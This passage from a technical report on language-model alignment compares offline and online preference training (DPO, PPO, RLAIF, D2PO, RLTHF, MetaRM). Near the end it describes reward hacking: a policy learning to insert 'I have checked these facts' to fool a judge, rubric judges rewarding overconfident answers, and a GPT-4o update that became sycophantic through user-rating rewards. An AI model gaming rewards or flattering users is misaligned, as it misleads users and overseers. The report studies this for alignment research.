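- **The loss handles offline data badly.** The researchers also trained policies simply to imitate the better answer in each pair. The gap remained on most of the datasets, although shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training.
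- **The policy is too small.** The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but it did not close.

The shuffling experiment suggests that timing matters, since the policy learned most from pairs that resembled its current outputs. A little shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling reduced performance considerably. Developers therefore probably don't need to sample new pairs at every step and can work in rounds instead.

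Fixed data was also more useful when it was closer to the starting model. Pairs that included an answer from the supervised model worked better than pairs in which both answers came from later policies. A developer who can afford to label only one batch of answers should therefore probably take them from the model it is about to train.

As the online policies changed, the preference model ranked their answers less accurately, and their performance eventually fell. They still did better than the offline policies, so sampling from the current policy is valuable even when the preference model is stale. However, these were small models with simulated labels, and the size of the gap may differ for commercial systems.

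### Fresh judgements, and a change of algorithm

Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback, described earlier, refreshes both the answers and the labels. In their human evaluation, online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC beat the offline versions about 66% of the time on average. Each method used the same loss function online and offline, but the 66% figure combines the benefit of fresh answers with that of fresh labels.

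*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two algorithms by training Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with the rest tied. Neither model received new human labels, but the PPO model also learned from new answers it generated during training, so the result does not show how much of its advantage came from the algorithm.

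PPO needed careful tuning to do this well. On APPS, a set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues measured how often a 34-billion-parameter model solved an introductory problem within five attempts. The rate was 38.6% for the supervised model. Basic PPO reduced it to 18.0%, while PPO with larger batches, normalised training signals and a gradually updated reference policy raised it to 44.4%. A team without the time or expertise to make these changes could reasonably have concluded that PPO did not work.

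The table shows what differed between the arms of each comparison.

| Comparison | Answers | Labels | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: offline and online IPO | Different | Same original labels; a model trained on them ranked the new answers | Same loss |
| Guo and colleagues: offline and online versions of three methods | Different | New AI judgements in the online arm | Same loss within each pair |
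| Xu and colleagues: DPO and PPO on dialogue | Different | Same human comparisons; PPO used a reward model to score new answers | Different |

None of these comparisons measures the value of fresh *human* labels. The clearest evidence on refreshing labels comes from the tests described earlier by OpenAI, Anthropic, and Asghari and colleagues, which held the number of labels constant.

### The coverage argument

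Song and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the advantage of online sampling. Offline methods need data covering every answer the policy might move to, while methods that sample from the policy need coverage only of answers near its starting point, because they can detect and penalise larger moves.

They measure coverage by the largest ratio between an answer's probability under a new policy and its probability under the reference policy that supplied the data:

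$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

*Global coverage* means that C stays below some limit for every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

A small example shows why DPO needs the stronger condition. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often and never writes C. With β = 1, let the best policy write A 60% of the time and B 40%. Now suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of A and B by 0.1 each. The gap between the rewards is still correct, so the loss does not change. But the policy writes A 54.3% of the time and B 36.2%, which leaves 9.5% for C. Because the reference policy never writes C, the KL divergence from it is infinite.

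Real language models give every answer some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but it could still be large. If the reference policy wrote C once in a billion answers, the new policy would write it 95 million times as often, and the fixed data would not show whether C was any good.

For both kinds of method, Song and colleagues prove an upper limit on the shortfall from the best policy. The limit is proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the reward on the reference policy's answers. For DPO, C has to cover every policy. For RLHF with a reward model whose scores lie between −R′ and R′, it has to cover only policies that satisfy

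$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The limit for RLHF is therefore never worse than DPO's and can be much better, but it may still be too loose to protect a policy in practice. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.05, the formula allows a KL divergence of 200 nats, about where Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies collapsed. C can also be very large even when KL divergence is moderate. The theory explains why sampling helps but does not predict how much.

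The proof also assumes a fixed reward model that is accurate on the old answers. The advantage in the theorem comes from sampling and from limits on the scores, not from new labels.

Song and colleagues used this idea to design HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty calculated from new answers the policy writes during training. Nobody labels these answers and no reward model scores them. The table shows results on Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

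| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the win rate by four to six points without any new labels, which supports the theory. It also did better than DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. HyPO's win rate on summaries was still lower than the published PPO win rates, so controlling KL divergence did not make up for everything DPO lacked.

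In the shuffled-data experiment by Tang and colleagues, the offline policy saw the same answers as the online policy and still did worse on most datasets, so coverage cannot fully explain the gap. One possible reason is that the offline policy lacked the penalty that HyPO applies to a policy's own new answers.

### Iterative DPO: refreshed data without PPO

Iterative DPO lies between offline DPO and PPO. It follows the rounds described earlier, collecting new pairs from the latest policy each time, but trains with DPO. Xiong et al. and *RLHF Workflow* describe such methods.

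The cost of labelling new pairs depends on who judges them. Using people, as was done for Llama 3, means paying for labels each time. Using a reward model avoids that cost, but the model can go stale. Methods such as *D2PO* (2024) fall between the two and are designed to need fewer human labels.

Xu and colleagues tested the cheaper version, in which a reward model labels the policy's new answers. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of safety and helpfulness. Each round used the previous round's policy as its reference. All the models in the table are 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 that had first learned to imitate the dataset's safe answers. The helpfulness score is relative to a published model.

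| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original comparisons | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 99.9% | −3.26 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Two rounds of iterative DPO nearly eliminated unsafe answers, a large gain from refreshed data. But the answers became and remained less helpful than with ordinary DPO, while PPO made the model both safe and helpful. Iteration closed more of the gap with PPO in the dialogue experiment, where GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%, compared with 42% to 30% for ordinary DPO.

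The programming experiments show that DPO can fail even with fresh, accurate labels. Test cases checked each program, so the labels were almost perfect. On the introductory APPS problems, the 34-billion-parameter model's score still fell from 38.6% to 34.2% after iterative DPO. The results were more extreme on CodeContest, a harder set, where Xu and colleagues let each model write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten.

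| Training | CodeContest problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% |
| DPO on programs from the dataset | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass through the data, the offline DPO model wrote mostly meaningless code. Iteration helped, but the model remained far worse than before DPO, so staleness cannot be DPO's only weakness on these tasks. The remaining gap may be partly because the APPS runs used correct programs from the dataset whenever the model had not written a correct one, so some of the preferred answers were still off-policy.

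### When a well-chosen fixed dataset is enough

The strongest recent evidence for fixed data comes from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), who argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred answers matters more than whether the data is on-policy. They used a large reward model to sort several answers to each prompt by quality, and trained an 8-billion-parameter supervised model from the Tülu 3 project on pairs of these answers. They varied either the preferred or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed.

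The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of general conversation, and are corrected for answer length. All the data came from UltraFeedback prompts. The supervised model scored 12.7.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium quality | Worst | 26.7 |
| High quality | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low quality | 34.5 |
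| Best | Medium quality | 34.2 |
| Best | High quality | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred answers raised the score by more than ten points, while changing the rejected answers moved it by less than three. Scores on the other tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, changed much less, so the result mostly applies to conversation.

Pan and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the policy that DPO approaches. If preferred answers come from a distribution π_w and rejected answers come independently from π_l, then

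$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

When β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, the last two distributions cancel and the trained policy matches π_w. DPO then imitates the preferred answers and cannot be expected to do much better than them. A related experiment supports this and shows that fresh answers add little if they appear only on the rejected side. Keeping the best answers fixed while sampling new rejected answers from the current policy scored 37.6, only slightly above the 35.8 from imitating the best answers alone.

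On-policy data still helped in a separate test. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. Better preferred answers alone raised the score by 8.7 points, so a developer whose preferred answers are poor should improve them before paying to refresh the dataset.

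These findings appear to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who gained little from a dataset of better answers. Both answers in each of their pairs came from the same strong policy, so the pairs may have had too little contrast. But their pairs from two different stages of training also worked poorly, and Pan and colleagues found that quality mattered even when the contrast was small. The studies also used different losses and models that differed roughly tenfold in size. No experiment here varies quality, closeness to the policy and model size together, so the disagreement is unresolved.

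Filtering old labels can help too. In the SafeRLHF experiment, Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both answers were unsafe. DPO's share of safe answers rose from 71.8% to 80.8%, and its helpfulness score rose from −1.62 to 2.46. DPO trained on the filtered data was more helpful than any round of iterative DPO, though less safe.

The case for fixed data is strongest when the model's own answers are worse than those in the dataset. Pan and colleagues' model had received only supervised training, and many of the answers in the dataset came from other models, so it had good examples to imitate. Once a model writes better answers than the dataset contains, it gains little from imitating them, and the developer needs new answers and someone able to judge them. Their experiments covered one stage of training and did not test how long the original data would remain useful.

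### How far the evidence applies to current models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 12 billion parameters, and the largest was the 34-billion-parameter programming model. None compared offline and online training on a leading commercial system. The trends with size are encouraging but incomplete. Larger models overoptimised less in the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, and the gap measured by Tang and colleagues narrowed with size but did not close.

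Fresh expert judgement is still the standard to match in work on newer models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. At one reference point, the expert scores Haiku's answers throughout training, which sets the target but would be impractical for ordinary language model training. At the other, Haiku grades its own answers. The researchers measure how much of the difference a limited number of expert judgements can recover. Both reference points use fresh answers, so comparing them isolates the quality of the judge, which the offline and online experiments above mostly left fixed.

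## How can a reward signal be kept current with fewer human labels?

Developers can use far fewer human labels by having a language model judge the answers, or by training a reward model on a small stream of new labels and using it to label the rest. They can also adapt an old reward model to a new policy without any new labels, but the evidence for this is weaker. Whichever method they use, developers who collect fewer comparisons have to maintain judge prompts or scoring rubrics instead, and they still need some human judgements to check that higher rewards mean better answers.

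### Language models as labellers

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the RLHF pipeline but uses a language model to compare answers. Lee and colleagues tested it on summaries and dialogue. They started their policies from Google's PaLM 2 Extra-Small and used the much larger PaLM 2 Large as the labeller. For each pair of answers, the labeller gave a probability that each was better, usually after writing out its reasoning. The researchers averaged these probabilities over both orders of the pair, trained a reward model on the results and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

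Human evaluators found little difference between the policies trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels, except on harmlessness.

| Human evaluation | Supervised model | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | – | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the supervised model's | – | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 88% | 76% |

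AI labels could therefore replace one round of human labels on these tasks. But the reward models in both arms learned from a fixed set of pairs, so both could go stale. Ordinary RLAIF makes labels cheaper, but each round a developer still has to label the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and wait for these steps to finish.

Lee and colleagues also tested *direct* RLAIF, which has no trained reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge reads each new answer and rates it from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability P(i) that the judge gives to each:

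$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

If the judge gives a 50% probability to a rating of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the score is 7.7. The researchers rescaled scores to run from −1 to 1, so 7.7 would become about 0.49, and used the rescaled scores as the reward.

On summaries, evaluators preferred direct RLAIF to the supervised model 74% of the time. They preferred ordinary RLAIF with an equally small labeller to the supervised model 68% of the time, and direct RLAIF to this ordinary version 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF avoids both staleness and the errors that come from training a reward model to imitate the judge. Their experiment does not separate these explanations, but retraining the reward model in rounds with labels from the same judge would have helped to do so.

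In direct RLAIF, the judge scores every answer the policy generates during training, so using a large judge takes a lot of computing. The researchers used PaLM 2 Extra-Small to reduce this. When it labelled pairs of summaries, its choices matched people's only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. Ordinary RLAIF runs the labeller only once per pair, so a developer can choose a better one.

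### Why a fixed judge can still be exploited

An off-the-shelf judge was not trained on earlier policies' answers, so it cannot go stale in the usual sense. It can still become less accurate on the current policy's answers, much as Agnihotri and Kapoor's frozen judge became overconfident on problems that the policy mostly failed.

Suppose a judge gives two extra points to any answer containing the sentence "I have checked these facts", whether or not it is true. If 1% of the first policy's answers contain the sentence, the judge overrates the average answer by 0.02 points. Training rewards the sentence, so later policies use it more often. Once 80% of answers contain it, the judge overrates the average answer by 1.6 points, even though the judge has not changed. This is the selection problem described earlier, and it can arise with any imperfect judge.

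A judge model can improve a policy that is no weaker than itself. In the helpfulness experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge and the initial policy were the same model, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to the initial one 66% of the time. But the policy loses no reward for mistakes the judge cannot recognise, so it can keep making them.

Direct RLAIF moves much of the upkeep to the judge's prompt, where small changes can matter a great deal. With detailed instructions, PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 77.4% of summary pairs, but adding eight worked examples to the prompt reduced this to 69.8%. Comparing prompts required 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task. A developer would have to recheck the prompt on answers from new policies, since a prompt that works on the first policy may fail on a later one. At the estimated Llama 2-Chat price, a check of 1,000 pairs would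 cost $5,640, about 1% of the cost of Meta's average weekly batch.

### A few new labels can train a reward model that labels the rest

Instead of removing human labels, a developer can make each one go further. *D2PO* introduces a method that does this during training:

1. The current policy writes pairs of answers, and a reward model picks the better one in each.
2. The policy trains on these machine-labelled pairs with the DPO loss.
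3. At intervals, an annotator labels a small selection of recent pairs.
4. The annotator's labels update the reward model, and the policy trains on them too.

The reward model trains only on the annotator's labels, never on its own. The method assumes that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them. If so, a few hundred human labels can make the reward model accurate on the current policy's other answers, and the reward model can then provide thousands of labels for training the policy.

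In a test on general chat prompts with a 7-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4 supplied 500 new preferences during training for $60 a run, or 12 cents per preference. The policy reached a higher average GPT-4 rating than the alternatives did with the same number of preferences. At $5.64 each, 500 human comparisons would cost $2,820. However, the experiment used no human labellers, and disagreements among them could make such a small batch less useful.

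*D2PO* gives clearer evidence on staleness from four simple tasks with a known correct reward, such as using as many different nouns as possible in a short text. A fixed reward model trained on 50,000 preferences from the initial distribution became less accurate as the policy changed, at times falling to about 50%, or chance level, on some tasks. The updated reward model stayed above chance, although it was trained on only 1,600 old preferences and 1,000 to 4,000 new ones. The policies on these tasks had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so a commercial model could need a very different number of labels.

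The extra machine labels brought no clear gain on the mathematical task and no consistent improvement for the chat models on AlpacaEval. Replacing the separate reward model with the policy's own implicit DPO reward made training fail on two of the four tasks, though it gave the best result on another. The paper suggests that noisy machine labels had impaired the policy's ability to judge. A separate reward model protects against this, but if the annotator's few labels miss a new fault, the reward model can mislabel thousands of pairs in the same way.

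*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the intermediate model adds. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy wrote four answers to each of 16,800 prompts. GPT rated about 1,700 of the answers, and an evaluator trained on those ratings scored the rest. The researchers then trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each prompt.

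Spreading 1,700 ratings to other answers raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.2 points and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 1.0 point when the prompt included five examples. Training the policy directly on the ratings improved the results by less than 0.1 points, so most of the benefit came from spreading them. The gains were still small, and the experiment covered only one round, so it does not show how long the evaluator would remain accurate.

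### Does it help to choose which pairs to label?

Active selection means choosing the examples whose labels should improve the reward model most. *D2PO* mostly used the pairs with the closest scores, where the reward model was least certain. This worked about as well as choosing pairs at random, and on one task random choice was better.

Uncertainty can be a poor guide to which pairs need human labels. A small score gap may mean only that two answers are almost equally good, and the reward model may be wrong about a pair with a large gap. In the length example, the straight-line reward model wrongly scores 400 words well above 200. A developer who labelled only the pairs with the smallest gaps would skip that pair and label answers of 195 and 200 words instead.

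Chen and colleagues looked for variety instead of uncertainty. They represented each item i by a list of numbers f(i) taken from a language model, so that similar items were close together. They then looked for a set S of n items that would leave no item far from a labelled one:

$$\min_{|S|=n}\;\max_i\;\min_{j\in S}\,\lVert f(i)-f(j)\rVert.$$

The table shows the change in the policy's scores with 1,700 ratings.

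| How the answers were chosen | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU, five examples | MMLU, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.18 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| For variety in the prompts | +1.33 | +1.26 | +0.54 |
| For variety in prompts and answers together | +1.24 | +1.38 | −0.07 |

Selecting which answers to label gained a few tenths of a point on most measures, but runs typically varied by 0.25 to 1.6 points. More ratings did not reliably help. With 4,800, the AlpacaEval 2 gains fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, even though the evaluator had become more accurate on its validation data. Chen and colleagues suspect overoptimisation, but the drop is also within the variation between runs. A developer who labels a random sample of the current policy's answers probably loses little, and can use the same sample to estimate the reward model's accuracy without the bias that choosing answers for uncertainty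 or variety would introduce.

### Can people label 6% of the data and get the same result?

A developer can also let an AI label everything and send people only the labels that look wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, developed mainly at Microsoft. GPT-4o first labels every pair in a fixed dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. If GPT-4o preferred answer A but the reward model scores B much higher, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data.

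The method automatically reverses the labels with the strongest conflicts and sends the next strongest group to people. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times by default, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The cycle then repeats on the same answers.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and on OpenAI's summary comparisons. Human labels for 6% of the first dataset raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and human labels for 7% of the second raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels did slightly better than those trained on full human labels. With no human labels, accuracy was still about 75% after five cycles of training.

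The reported reduction in human labels depends on how the researchers created the "human" labels. They took them from the public datasets instead of hiring new annotators. Because those datasets contain many errors, they first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the ones it contradicted (25% of Anthropic's and 20% of OpenAI's). They treated the resulting labels as correct, both when supplying the 6% or 7% of labels counted as human and when measuring accuracy.

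The researchers had used the other 94% of the pairs to clean the human labels in the experiment, so those labels were better than the ones a developer would get by paying people to label only 6%. Reversing labels that contradict one reward model's predictions also makes the dataset easier for another to predict. Accuracy near 90% would be remarkable on ordinary comparisons, given that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The experiment shows that targeted labels can be much more useful than random ones, but it does not establish that 6% is enough.

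It does not test staleness either, since no new policy wrote any of the answers. A developer would have to apply the method to each new policy's answers, and the savings could be smaller if GPT-4o labeled them less accurately. The method also depends on the AI's mistakes being inconsistent. If GPT-4o always labels a confident wrong answer as better, the reward model learns to score it higher, and because the score matches the label, the method doesn't send the pair to people for review. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the labels that look most reliable.

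### Giving old comparisons new weights

Some methods use no new labels at all. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. If π₁ is the supervised model that wrote the answers and π is the current policy, the ideal weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

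If the current policy is three times as likely as the supervised model to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times in the reward model's training. With unlimited data, this weighting produces a reward model as good on the current policy's answers as one trained on fresh comparisons. It assumes that the policy's answers have changed but people's preferences have not. It also requires the supervised model's probability for every answer, which rules out datasets whose answers came from unknown models.

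The weights become extreme when answers are long because the probability ratios of all the tokens multiply. If two answers have 100 tokens each and every token becomes 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 190 million. A few such pairs would dominate the training. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 190 million into 1.02, and added a second adjustment to limit large weights further. This makes training stable but removes most of the correction the theory calls for.

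In the main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter policy summarised Reddit posts, and a larger reward model replaced human judges. The method raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. It retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training answers and took 19% longer than PPO.

Besides reweighting, the researchers reset PPO's critic at each retraining and then measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the supervised model. They tested these changes separately in single runs.

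| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new starting point for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the starting point of the KL penalty accounts for almost eight of the twelve points gained and doesn't require correcting the reward model. The remaining four points may come from reweighting, but single runs are weak evidence for a difference of that size. The gains were smaller on chatbot prompts, at about three percentage points for each of the two models tested.

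Weighting cannot help when the relevant answers are missing. If the supervised model wrote no 400-word answers, no weights on its 50-word and 150-word answers will show that 400 words is too long. The method suits a policy that has changed how often it gives familiar kinds of answer, but a new kind of answer still requires new comparisons.

### Making a reward model separate new answers

MetaRM, the method that Dou and colleagues introduced, samples unlabelled answers from the latest policy and uses them to change how the reward model learns from old comparisons. For k answers to a prompt, it measures how far apart the reward model's scores r_i are:

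$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_i-r_j|\big).$$

Each training step first changes the reward model temporarily to increase J, which measures how much the model separates the new answers. It then calculates the ordinary loss on old comparisons with the changed model and uses the result to update the original model. In effect, the reward model learns more from old comparisons that also help it separate the new answers.

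The researchers ran several rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without collecting new human comparisons. On helpfulness prompts, human evaluators preferred the policy to the supervised model 44% of the time after the first round, 65% after the second, 69% after the third and 65% after the fourth. The remaining cases include ties. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so the drop in the fourth round could be chance. But performance also fell after the third round on harmlessness and after the fourth on summaries, according to both human evaluators and GPT-4.

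The policies also did better than one trained with ordinary PPO, but the comparison favoured MetaRM because it used the best of several MetaRM rounds. The experiment did not include an ordinary reward model retrained on the same schedule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new training step and how much from additional reinforcement learning.

The measure J uses the size of each gap and ignores its direction. If the reward model scores the worse of two answers slightly higher, widening the gap increases J but makes the error larger. The right direction has to come from the old comparisons, so the method assumes that what distinguished good answers from bad ones before still does. In the length example, that assumption is false, and a wider gap between the scores of 200-word and 400-word answers would push the policy further towards answers that are too long.

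In the fourth round, the reward kept rising although evaluators found the answers no better. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still depend on people or GPT-4 to decide when to stop. MetaRM saves the cost of new training labels, but the developer still has to pay for evaluation after every round.

### What developers do in practice

Verifiable rewards, such as those in Tülu 3, come from a program that checks the model's answer, so they need neither human comparisons nor a learned reward model. They work only where a program can do this, as in much of mathematics and coding. Developers need another reward for most advice, conversation and creative writing.

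*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes a model that compares pairs of its own answers to open-ended prompts and ranks them against written rubrics. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps training this judge on the policy's latest answers to prompts with checkable results, so the judge changes along with the policy without a new batch of human comparisons each time. The method assumes that learning to recognise a correct proof or working program also makes the model a better judge of essays.

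A rubric is easier to change than a reward model because a developer can rewrite a rule without collecting thousands of comparisons. But someone first has to notice that the rule is causing harm. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous. A policy trained against such a rubric can learn to leave out doubts that a reader would want to know, and a rubric judge that applies the rule correctly will not flag this.

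Product users are another source of judgements. They always react to the latest model's answers, so their feedback stays current, and each judgement costs little. Their feedback can also expose errors in a reward model, as it did in Meta's live test of its character model.

User feedback is less reliable as a reward, because people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automatic evaluations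 and tests with users looked good.
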